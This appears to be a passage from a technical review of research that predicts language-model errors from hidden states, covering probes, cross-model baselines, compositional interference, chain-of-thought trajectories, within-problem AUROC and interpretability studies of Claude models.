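The trivia direction was almost useless on GSM8K, where it classified 50 percent of answers correctly. It worked well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on word problems that need several steps, so mathematics itself isn't the obstacle. A direction calculated from GSM8K questions did somewhat better, classifying 65 to 67 percent of answers correctly. The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on mathematics did better still. A model's states thus contain some signal of failure on multi-step problems, but it differs from the signal that the model lacks a fact.

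This is a serious limitation for compositional errors, because none of these three studies checked whether the model knew every fact the question required. A probe that detects unfamiliar subjects can predict many wrong answers while missing the cases where the model knows both facts but fails to combine them.

### Another model's hidden state as the baseline

Any capable model that reads a question will form some representation of how hard it is. So if Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's errors as well as Qwen's own do, the probe is probably detecting a property of the question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus* with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they trained one probe to predict its errors from its own hidden states, and others to predict the same errors from the states of the other two models and of an embedding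 model of similar size.

On complete test sets, a model's own states had no general advantage for predicting its errors. Gemma's states beat the best alternative by 0.017 to 0.021 AUROC on three sets of factual questions, but for Llama and Qwen the difference was between −0.012 and 0.002. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better. On mathematics, no model's own states beat the best alternative.

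But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 77 percent of the mathematics problems, so a signal in Llama that predicts whether Llama will succeed will usually predict Qwen's result too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the unchanged probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

On the factual questions where the models disagreed, each model's own states were the better predictor of its errors in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.015 to 0.034. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 or 15, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was still no consistent advantage on the mathematics problems. Adding a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave similar results, although its own states had no advantage on one of the three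 factual tests.

These gains are small and start from a very low level. The published differences imply that the models' own states reached AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions. The test also puts the outside models at a disadvantage. If a Llama state partly reflects whether Llama will succeed, it will mislead a probe predicting Qwen's success on the questions where the two models have opposite results, which could exaggerate the lead. However, the models' own states also beat the embedding model, which doesn't have this problem because it doesn't answer questions.

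The mathematics result doesn't prove that a model's own states add nothing, because Ashuach and colleagues probed the model's own states and the outside states separately. Two sets of states can predict equally well and still each contain information that the other lacks. Conditional probing would compare a probe on the outside states alone with a probe on both sets together.

Another of their experiments tested how much of the probes' accuracy comes from individual words. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the models only that list, and trained new probes on the resulting states to predict errors on the full question. On the three factual tests, the new probes kept 54, 75 and 74 percent of the original probes' lead over chance. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they kept 76 percent, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a difficult topic. On GSM1K,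 a set of school word problems similar to GSM8K, they kept none of it. Those problems are hard because of how the quantities relate, which a list of nouns leaves out.

### Errors that a model repeats

A further weakness concerns mistakes that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models trivia and science questions. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers, with some randomness in the choice of words, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Their probes were small neural networks that read the hidden state after the answer, which gave them more information than the probes above had.

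Even so, they did much worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.925 when the errors varied between samples and 0.792 when they didn't. Across the four models tested, the drop ranged from about 0.06 to 0.14 when training and test questions came from the same set. As expected, methods that treat agreement between samples as a sign of correctness did no better than chance, with AUROCs around or below 0.5.

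Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Between the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A falsehood that a model has learned thoroughly may look much like knowledge in the model's internal activity. Strong shortcuts could produce such errors too, although Tan and colleagues didn't test two-hop questions.

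Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, only 9.6 percent led Llama 3.1 70B to do the same. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the answer, trained a probe on its states, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the model's own states + λ × score from the other model's states

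They chose λ on separate validation questions. The combination raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.792 to 0.866. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's states added nothing. A larger model can often answer the question correctly, which is enough to detect a wrong answer but doesn't explain how the smaller model produced it.

### Predicting failures from overlapping concepts

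All the predictors described so far learned from a record of the model's successes and failures on similar questions. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead started from a proposed cause of compositional errors and used it to predict which questions the model should get wrong.

Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to interference between features. A common hypothesis is that networks represent each feature, such as being in Spanish or being about a capital city, as a direction in the space of hidden states. A network has far more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose two features are both active with strength 1, and a later layer measures one of them by how far the state extends in its direction. The result is 1 if the directions are at right angles, but 1.6 if their cosine similarity is 0.6, because part of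 the other feature is counted too. A perfect decoder could separate the two features if only a few features were active and there were no noise. Lu and colleagues assume that real networks decode imperfectly, so they make more errors when combining concepts whose directions overlap.

They measure this with a score called compositional interference:

CI = the largest value, over all active concepts i, of (1/n) × (sum of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over the other concepts j)

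where n is the number of concepts and aᵢ is the direction for concept i. With two concepts, CI is half the absolute cosine similarity.

They first tried it on small transformers that they trained to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In every network except some that made almost no errors, commands with higher interference were more likely to fail. In 13 settings with enough failures to analyse, the correlation between interference and correctness ranged from −0.04 to −0.28. In 11 of them, interference predicted errors better than either how often the words appeared in training or how often they appeared together. The relation also generally held among commands with the same number of concepts.

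Lu and colleagues also compared 75 networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For each network, they ranked all 75 sets of interference scores by how well they predicted its errors, with 75 as the best rank. The network's own scores had an average rank of 42, compared with 38 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what interference predicts is shared by networks with the same training data. Similarly, Ashuach and colleagues found that a large model's own states predicted its errors only slightly better than other models' states did.

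For two-hop questions in pretrained models, they used the tasks of Khandelwal and Pavlick and added some of their own. To predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, they ran it on two prompts, one asking for the author of *1984* and the other for the birth year of George Orwell. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, without running the combined question. They kept only questions whose parts the model answered correctly.

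Raw hidden states needed a correction before this worked. States from the same type of task cluster together whatever the question, so the angles between them mostly reflect the type of task. Lu and colleagues therefore subtracted each cluster's average state from the states in it, and the table shows the results after this correction. The ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how strongly failures are concentrated among the questions with the highest interference. A random ranking would have a score equal to the failure rate.

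| Model | Failure rate | Ranking score | Correlation with correctness, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

The paper's headline correlation for Llama is much stronger, at −0.855 (an appendix puts its size at 0.885), but it compares interference with average accuracy across groups of questions sorted by interference. Averaging removes nearly all the other differences in difficulty between questions. If accuracy fell steadily from 30 percent in the lowest group to 15 percent in the highest, the correlation across groups would be close to −1, yet interference would still predict correctness on single questions poorly. A correlation of −0.21 for single questions means interference accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in correctness. If the scores were normally distributed,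 it would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64.

Interference also predicted which facts a model can recall in English but not in another language. Lu and colleagues treat recall in another language as combining a fact with that language. They measured interference by comparing the hidden state for the English question with the main directions of variation in text in the other language. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation for single questions was negative in all ten languages, from −0.08 in Chinese to −0.29 in Dutch. In two other models, interference ranked failures better than chance in 19 of 20 model-language pairs, all except Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. They suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts directly in Chinese and so not need to combine them with the language.

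A surface explanation remains possible for the two-hop results. Lu and colleagues controlled for word frequency only in the small networks, where they had the training data. They also didn't compare interference with a predictor based only on which task a question belongs to. Such a predictor could be a strong baseline, because the compositionality gap varies so much between these tasks. But interference was still related to failure within groups of similar tasks, so the choice of task is unlikely to explain everything.

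Interference predicts errors less accurately than a good trained probe, but it is better evidence about what causes them. A probe's training selects whichever weights fit the recorded errors, so the probe can succeed whether high values of some number in the hidden state go with right or wrong answers. The interference hypothesis specifies in advance which quantity should predict errors and in which direction, so finding more errors among concepts at right angles would have counted against it.

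Before Lu and colleagues subtracted the cluster averages, the correlation for Llama was +0.178 instead of the expected negative value. Their explanation is reasonable: tasks with higher interference overall also happened to be easier, which hid the negative relation within each group of tasks. But subtracting the averages gave them some freedom to find the expected result, as did choosing the layer on a tenth of the data. The method also worked in OLMo and Qwen2.5 with automatically chosen clusters, which reduces this concern.

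Researchers can also test a specified mechanism by intervening on the model. If overlap causes the errors, moving the two concepts' directions further apart while the model processes the combined question should correct some of them, and increasing the overlap should make the model fail on questions it normally gets right. Lu and colleagues tried neither intervention. They also didn't check whether the two directions, which they took from separate prompts, are active together when the model reads the combined question. Khandelwal and Pavlick found correct answers without a readable intermediate, which is a reason to doubt that both directions are active then.

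## Hidden states during written reasoning

The hidden states across a chain of thought record a model's whole attempt at a problem, including mistakes made 2,000 tokens in, which a probe that reads only the state before the answer can't detect. Several groups have searched these records for the point where wrong solutions start to differ from right ones. They found clear differences, but mostly by comparing attempts at different problems, so the differences may reflect how hard the problems were rather than how the attempts went.

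### A chain of thought as a path

The numbers in a hidden state can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. At a fixed layer, the states of successive tokens then form a path. If h(t, l) is the state at token t and layer l, the two basic measures are

change per token = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

change per layer = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Adding up the changes per token gives the length of the path. The distance between the first state and the last is the net displacement, and

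directness = net displacement / path length

A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that ends where it began has a directness of 0. These measures don't depend on what the states represent, so a large change may reflect a step forward in the argument or just the start of a new sentence.

### Late differences between right and wrong solutions

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to begin every step of a GSM8K solution with the word "Step". They recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" and just before the final answer. The table shows the average distance between these states in the last layer.

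| From | To | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-to-last step | Last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step | Final answer | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions start out almost identically, but by the last move those of incorrect solutions travel about 12 percent less far. Classifiers trained on these states to tell the two groups apart reached an average AUROC of only about 0.63 across layers when given the first two or three steps. When given the last move and the state before the answer, they averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at the best layer. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and balancing the solutions for length hardly lowered the classifier's score.

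Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness depends on the path the model takes to its final state as well as on the state itself. In their results, however, the path plays a small role, because a classifier using the state before the answer reached 0.81 without any information about movement. That state also comes very late. The last step of a school mathematics problem usually contains the result, so the classifier may be detecting whether a finished calculation is correct rather than predicting an outcome. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a set of logic questions, where 56 percent of the gradable answers stated the correct conclusion before the line reserved for it.

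The signal also depends on format. When Sun and colleagues applied the classifier to GSM8K solutions that the model wrote without a prescribed format, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.60. AUROC was 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.64 on general knowledge questions.

They also tried to prevent the errors. Whenever the classifier predicted a failure, they made the model write another step before answering. This corrected 26 of the 90 flagged errors but made 14 right answers wrong. In another experiment, when a state strayed too far from the average path of correct solutions, they pushed it back towards that path. Accuracy rose from 67.7 to 75.4 percent on problems with seven steps, but barely changed on problems with five or fewer. The late states evidently influence the answer, but as with repairs to two-hop errors, this doesn't show that straying from the path caused the mistakes.

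### More movement, or less?

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* combines the two basic measures into a score called StALT. For each token, it averages the change per token over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the state has just changed a lot:

weight of layer l = e^(change per layer at l) / sum of e^(change per layer) over all layers

The score for an attempt is the average over its tokens. In reasoning models from three families, correct attempts scored higher than incorrect ones. The difference was clearest in mathematics and the natural sciences and much less clear in subjects such as history and law. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without long-form reasoning training, showed no consistent difference, so training in mathematics alone doesn't seem to produce one.

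In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They averaged the hidden states of three reasoning models over blocks of 500 tokens and measured the path between blocks. The hidden states moved more in total during incorrect attempts, and this total movement distinguished correct from incorrect attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74.

The results are compatible because StALT is an average per token and the other measure is a sum. Suppose a correct attempt makes 20 moves of size 1.0 and an incorrect one makes 40 moves of size 0.8. The incorrect attempt's moves are smaller, but they add up to 32 rather than 20. Reasoning models tend to write more when they fail, so length alone could produce much of the difference in total movement. StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B's attempts of roughly equal length, so length is less likely to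 explain that score.

Vilas and colleagues also measured how well each move lines up with the overall direction from start to finish, and got an AUROC of 0.73. If all moves have the same size, this measure equals the directness of the path, which depends strongly on length. In a walk where every step goes in a random direction, net displacement grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Directness is then about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, even though the steps are just as random.

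Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, corrected for this. They fitted a line that predicts directness from the length of the text,

directness = a + b × log(number of tokens) + remainder

and used only the remainder. Their question was how the path changes with the difficulty of a problem, which they estimated from the success rates of 32 models. The table shows the median rank correlation between difficulty and corrected directness.

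| Task | Reasoning models | Comparable models without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logical satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Before the correction for length, the programming figure for the reasoning models was −0.73, and the model's path seemed to wind more on harder problems. After the correction, the path on harder problems was straighter than expected. Comparing the shapes of right and wrong attempts without such a correction risks getting the direction of the effect wrong.

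Correcting for length doesn't also correct for difficulty, however. In the programming problems, Gjølbye and colleagues found that difficulty was still visible in the path after the correction, and it was already visible in the first tenth of the text. Right and wrong attempts of equal length may therefore follow different paths only because the problems differ in difficulty. They found an association but didn't show that it was causal. When they pushed the hidden states along the direction that encodes difficulty, the shape of the path didn't change in proportion to the push.

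### Attempts to name the stage that failed

Distances can't identify what went wrong. In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to do so with CauTrace, a method that uses probes for seven activities. To answer whether someone born in 2000 could vote in the United States in 2017, for example, the model has to take in the conditions, recall the voting age, combine the two, calculate that the person is 17, and keep to a yes-or-no answer. Ding and colleagues call these five activities support. The other two are commitment, in which the model settles on "no", and verification, in which it checks that answer.

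They compared correct answers with answers that they classed as fully hallucinated, and calculated

verification ratio = average verification score / average commitment score

They also measured whether the attention and feed-forward sublayers change the support scores in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1).

| Model | Verification ratio, correct | Verification ratio, failed | Sublayer agreement, correct | Sublayer agreement, failed |
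|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.06 | 1.28 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.47 | 1.18 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.78 | 0.59 | −0.57 | −0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.47 | 0.72 | −0.56 | −0.60 |

Across all four models, the ratio was 4.17 in correct attempts and 1.07 in failed ones. It was also lower in failed attempts in four models outside the Qwen2.5 series, which makes this Ding and colleagues' most consistent result. Sublayer agreement was lower in failed attempts in three of the original four models but higher in the smallest. Timing also varied by model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, verification was centred about 4 positions before commitment in correct attempts and 21 positions after it in failed ones, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models showed no significant shift. Ding and colleagues measured this gap in positions rather than as a share of the text, so it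 would widen if failed attempts were simply longer.

The low ratio doesn't show that models fail because they don't check their answers. The right and wrong answers come from different questions in nine collections, and some kinds of question may need more checking. The ratio also falls if commitment rises and verification stays the same. Verification was measured with a probe trained on approximate labels, so the measure may not match actual checking.

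Ding and colleagues then sorted the failures into five categories, such as committing too early or checking an answer without revising it. A simple classifier built from their own definitions recognized 99 percent of the early commitments and 84 percent of the unrevised answers, but only 25 percent of the cases where the model lost track of a rule and 9 percent of those where support was fragmented. At least two of the five categories therefore overlap too much to be used to diagnose a single error.

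Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, defined the failing step as the one at which an attempt becomes unrecoverable. They cut off failed attempts by two Qwen3 reasoning models at many points and had the model continue 4 to 16 times from each point. If almost no continuations succeeded even when the model started from the problem alone, they classed the problem as beyond the model. If some continuations succeeded from every point tested, they classed the attempt as a near miss. The remaining attempts were recoverable at first and then reached a failing step.

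More than half of the failures were on problems that were beyond the model's ability from the start. When an attempt went wrong partway, the decisive step came at a median of 70 to 75 percent of the way through the text.

The hidden states were little help in finding that step. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always places the step at the same fraction of the text's length. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the decisive step failed to beat the rule in all ten runs. An average of five probes beat it, but in only one of two training set-ups. The labels are noisy because there were so few continuations per point, so probes trained on better data might find more information in the states.

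The ranking of failed attempts also varied between probes. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a standard correctness probe gave higher scores to attempts that were lost partway than to near misses. A probe trained on how often continuations succeeded ranked the two groups in the opposite order from the same hidden states. A probe's ranking of failures may therefore reflect the probe's training as much as what the model was doing.

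### Splitting a score into problem and attempt

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why most of these comparisons can't separate a bad attempt from a hard problem. In some of the right–wrong pairs behind an AUROC, both attempts are at the same problem, and in the rest they are at different problems. If λ is the share of same-problem pairs, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

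A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at that problem, so every pair of attempts at the same problem is tied and the score's within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUROC can still be very high.

Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. This gives ten right and ten wrong attempts, which form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. Each attempt's score is its problem's pass rate, 0.9 for the easy problem and 0.1 for the hard one.

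| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ is 0.18, and the score has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 even though it contains no information about individual attempts. If it also separated right from wrong attempts perfectly within each problem, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.99. Pooled AUROC is therefore a poor way to detect the within-problem information that matters for explaining an error.

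Sun and colleagues had the model answer each question once, without randomness, so there are no same-problem pairs and λ is zero. Their 0.87 therefore comes only from comparing attempts at different problems. Vilas and colleagues sampled five attempts per problem, but same-problem pairs still make up less than one percent of all pairs in their set of 198 science questions.

Researchers can control for problem difficulty in two ways. If they have a single attempt per problem, they can count only a probe's improvement over a question-only baseline. Many attempts per problem allow the stricter within-problem evaluation, which doesn't depend on how well a baseline measures difficulty.

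Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. He used 192,315 published solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, and scored each solution by how often the model's other solutions to the same problem were right, without looking at the question or the solution itself. For 92 percent of the problems, he had only one other solution to use. The AUROC was 0.873. On 64 difficult science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama 3.3 70B, the same method gave an AUROC of 0.917.

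Published probes of written reasoning score between 0.79 and 0.95. The overlap doesn't prove that they read difficulty, since the mixtures of problems differ, but it does show that scores in this range need no information about the attempt. (The pass rate of the other attempts isn't a pure question-only score. In the example above, a right attempt at the easy problem would get 8/9 and the wrong one 9/9, so within a problem this score always ranks the wrong attempts higher. That works against it and makes 0.873 slightly low as an estimate of what difficulty can do.)

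### The first tokens of an attempt

Bulut then re-examined a 2025 result from Joey David, who had reported that a probe could predict whether a reasoning model would succeed when the model had written only four tokens, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut rebuilt the experiment with a public collection of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions to 128 mathematics problems, with 256 solutions per problem. He ran the recorded texts through a compressed version of the model to recover the hidden states and trained the same kind of probe.

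On a sample of eight attempts per problem, the probe reached 0.849, close to the original figure. He then tested the same probe within individual problems, using the 22 that had enough right and wrong attempts. These had 5,632 attempts, 2,178 of them failures. The AUROC was 0.496, with a 95 percent interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed close to chance at all nine later points he tested, up to token 512.

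The pooled score also fell, from 0.849 after 4 tokens to 0.586 after 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onwards. Bulut's explanation is that the first few states still hold information from the prompt, including how hard the problem is, which fades as the model writes. This agrees with Lugoloobi and colleagues' finding that a problem's difficulty is readable before the model writes anything.

A probe trained across problems might miss a signal that exists within individual problems, so Bulut ran two further checks after seeing the main results. In the first, he subtracted each problem's average state before training, which removes most of the information about difficulty. The new probe was at chance after 4 tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.556 after 32, and mostly stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. In the second, he trained a separate probe for each problem. For three of the 22 problems,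 these probes could separate right from wrong attempts after only 4 tokens, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92.

Those three problems account for 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered with little reasoning. This difference is visible in the hidden states from the first tokens, but it is also visible in the length of the finished text. The third problem's failures were of normal length, so it is the only one of the 22 with a clear early difference that length doesn't explain.

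Bulut also ran a test with rules fixed in advance, on 89 mathematics problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The question-only baseline used the problem's official difficulty, its topic, simple counts from its text and the identity of the model. Adding fifteen measures of the first 512 tokens, including changes in hidden states, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 33 attempts in the final test, the interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. This test is therefore much weaker evidence than the within-problem result.

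### Are there turning points in the text?

If failure isn't visible at the start, success may begin at a later moment of insight. Researchers usually look for one by cutting a solution at various points and letting the model continue from each. If continuations from token 500 fail but those from token 1,000 succeed, something important seems to have happened in between.

Bulut points out that the remaining work may simply have become short enough to fit the token limit. He therefore compared each continuation with new attempts that had the same total budget:

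advantage = success rate when continuing from token t − success rate when starting afresh with t + 1,024 tokens

where 1,024 is the number of reasoning tokens that the continuation may use. Among 178 combinations of a problem and a model, only one had a partial solution that gave the model a large advantage and that a moderately longer fresh attempt couldn't replace. The partial solutions were still useful. In all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, continuing beat starting again, but with more tokens a fresh attempt could usually reach the same success rate.

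The comparison also showed that a model can fail because its token limit is too low, which has little to do with wording or a faulty step. On one group of problems, Ministral solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79 percent with 8,192, while Gemma stayed at 10 to 12 percent whatever its limit. The label "wrong" covers both failures that more tokens would fix and failures that they would not, so a probe trained on such labels may learn which problems need long solutions. Kirin ran into this problem with GSM8K, where 61 percent of a model's answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. When he doubled the limit, 94 percent of the answers that he could grade were correct.

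### What may survive the comparison

Bulut's within-problem result covers the first 512 tokens of mathematics solutions by one 7-billion-parameter model. He leaves open whether hidden states carry information about an attempt in larger models, in other subjects or at the points where a model writes down an intermediate answer. Probes at such points have reached AUROCs above 0.9. Bulut predicts that these figures will shrink too under a within-problem test, but he hasn't run one.

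The results of Subhnil and colleagues give a reason to expect late signals to do better than early ones. If a problem is beyond the model, every attempt fails, so there are no successful attempts to distinguish from the failed ones. If an attempt goes wrong 70 percent of the way through, its first few hundred tokens contain no error to detect. Both kinds of error would produce Bulut's result at the start of the reasoning and the divergence that Sun and colleagues found at the end.

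Some evidence already suggests that hidden states reflect differences between attempts at the same problem. Vilas and colleagues started five attempts at each problem, stopped them after 2,000 tokens, and used a classifier to choose one to finish based on how its hidden states had changed. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, the chosen attempt did better than a majority vote among all five finished attempts. Problem difficulty can't guide this choice, because it is the same for all five. But the published comparison doesn't include an attempt picked at random, and one of the three tests has only 30 problems.

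Kirin's experiment bears more directly on the question. He tested Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, on logic questions, using a probe that read only the first 48 tokens of answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs. The answers could be at most 448 tokens long, so the first 48 tokens were more than a tenth of any answer, a larger share than they would be of Bulut's long solutions. On GSM8K, where the model was nearly always right, the same test was inconclusive.

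Kirin trained a language model to read the same 48 tokens as text, and it did about as well as the probe. Comparing attempts at the same problem holds the question fixed, but the attempts still differ in their text, which anyone can read without access to hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for probing finished attempts. Their correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

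Probes can also exploit a state's position in the text. Sun and colleagues could tell the state before Step 1 from all others with more than 99 percent accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position when testing probes that predict which chain-of-thought states will recover the right answer when patched into another run. The control probes are trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC, so the states that recover the answer differ from the others in more than position, although the control doesn't hold the problem fixed.

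None of the studies of late divergence has yet met all of these conditions. A study that did would need many attempts at each problem by a large reasoning model, hidden states from late in the text but before the answer appears, and a comparison with a reader of the same text.

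## Evidence from commercial models

Most studies of model internals so far have used open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, because only the developers of commercial models can record those models' hidden states. The most detailed published work on commercial models comes from Anthropic, which has examined several of its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them, although they can try the methods on open models.

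### Replacing Texas with California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". This is a two-hop question whose bridge entity is Texas.

To trace the computation, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward sublayers. This network has 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. An attribution graph maps which features were active on a prompt and how strongly they influenced each other and the answer. In the Dallas graph, features for the city activated features for Texas. Together with features for "capital", these activated features that promote the word "Austin". The model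 also used a shortcut to the same answer at the same time, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had expected of language models in 2024.

The graph describes an imitation of Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it named something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

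The last result is the most convincing because the experimenters could predict the new answer, as in the swap of John Lennon for Dolly Parton. It also shows that a wrong bridge entity is enough to cause a wrong answer when the rest of the chain works, but it doesn't show how many ordinary errors happen this way.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The imitation takes its attention weights from the original run, so the graph can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. This matters for errors in particular because several explanations of errors in open models place the failure in attention.

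### Swapping intermediate answers in newer models

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) extended the swap to 50 two-hop prompts and three newer models. It used a readout called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one list of numbers changes another, here an early hidden state and the final ones. Averaging these matrices over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J for each layer, and the reading is

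p = softmax(norm(J h) · W)

If J left h unchanged, this method would be the logit lens. The experimenters also tried the tuned lens, but it tended to predict the final output and miss the intermediate answers.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The experimenters then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the hidden states, leaving the rest of those states unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across the 50 prompts, such swaps made the predicted new answer the model's first choice in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

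The swap might have worked only because the direction for "ant" also contains some "6". To check this, the experimenters also swapped the answers directly and compared the two swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, so the models apparently used the intermediate before computing the answer.

The unsuccessful swaps are harder to interpret. In a related test, the experimenters swapped a concept named in the prompt, such as France for China, and the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly readable. In those cases, the model may not have relied on the concept, or it may have represented it in a form that the lens misses. The basic lens covers only single-token concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version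 finds intermediate answers more reliably.

The lens can also show more than one unwritten step. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The sum 21 reached the top of the readings first, about 71 percent of the way up the network. The product 42 followed at about 79 percent, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation. The values appeared in the order a person would compute them, whereas Liu and colleagues found a reversed order in Llama 3's four-hop questions.

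Another experiment produced something close to a compositionality gap. At each token, the experimenters removed the ten most active lens directions over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The model still wrote fluently and did much of its routine processing, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The paper lists recalling a single fact among the tasks that don't depend on these directions, so a model damaged in this way can know the separate facts and still fail to combine them. A weak or missing intermediate result is therefore a plausible cause of ordinary failures, but the experimenters created this fault themselves, and researchers would still have to show that it occurs when an undamaged model gets a question wrong.

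### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A lens gives a list of words, which may not be enough to understand an unexpected error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that gives whole paragraphs. One module, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a description of it. A second module, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers in the original state.

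Both modules start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that the hidden state comes from. The researchers first train them on summaries of text written by another Claude model, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. Then they train the two modules together, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. If h is the original state, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average state, the quality of the reconstruction is

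share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average state. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

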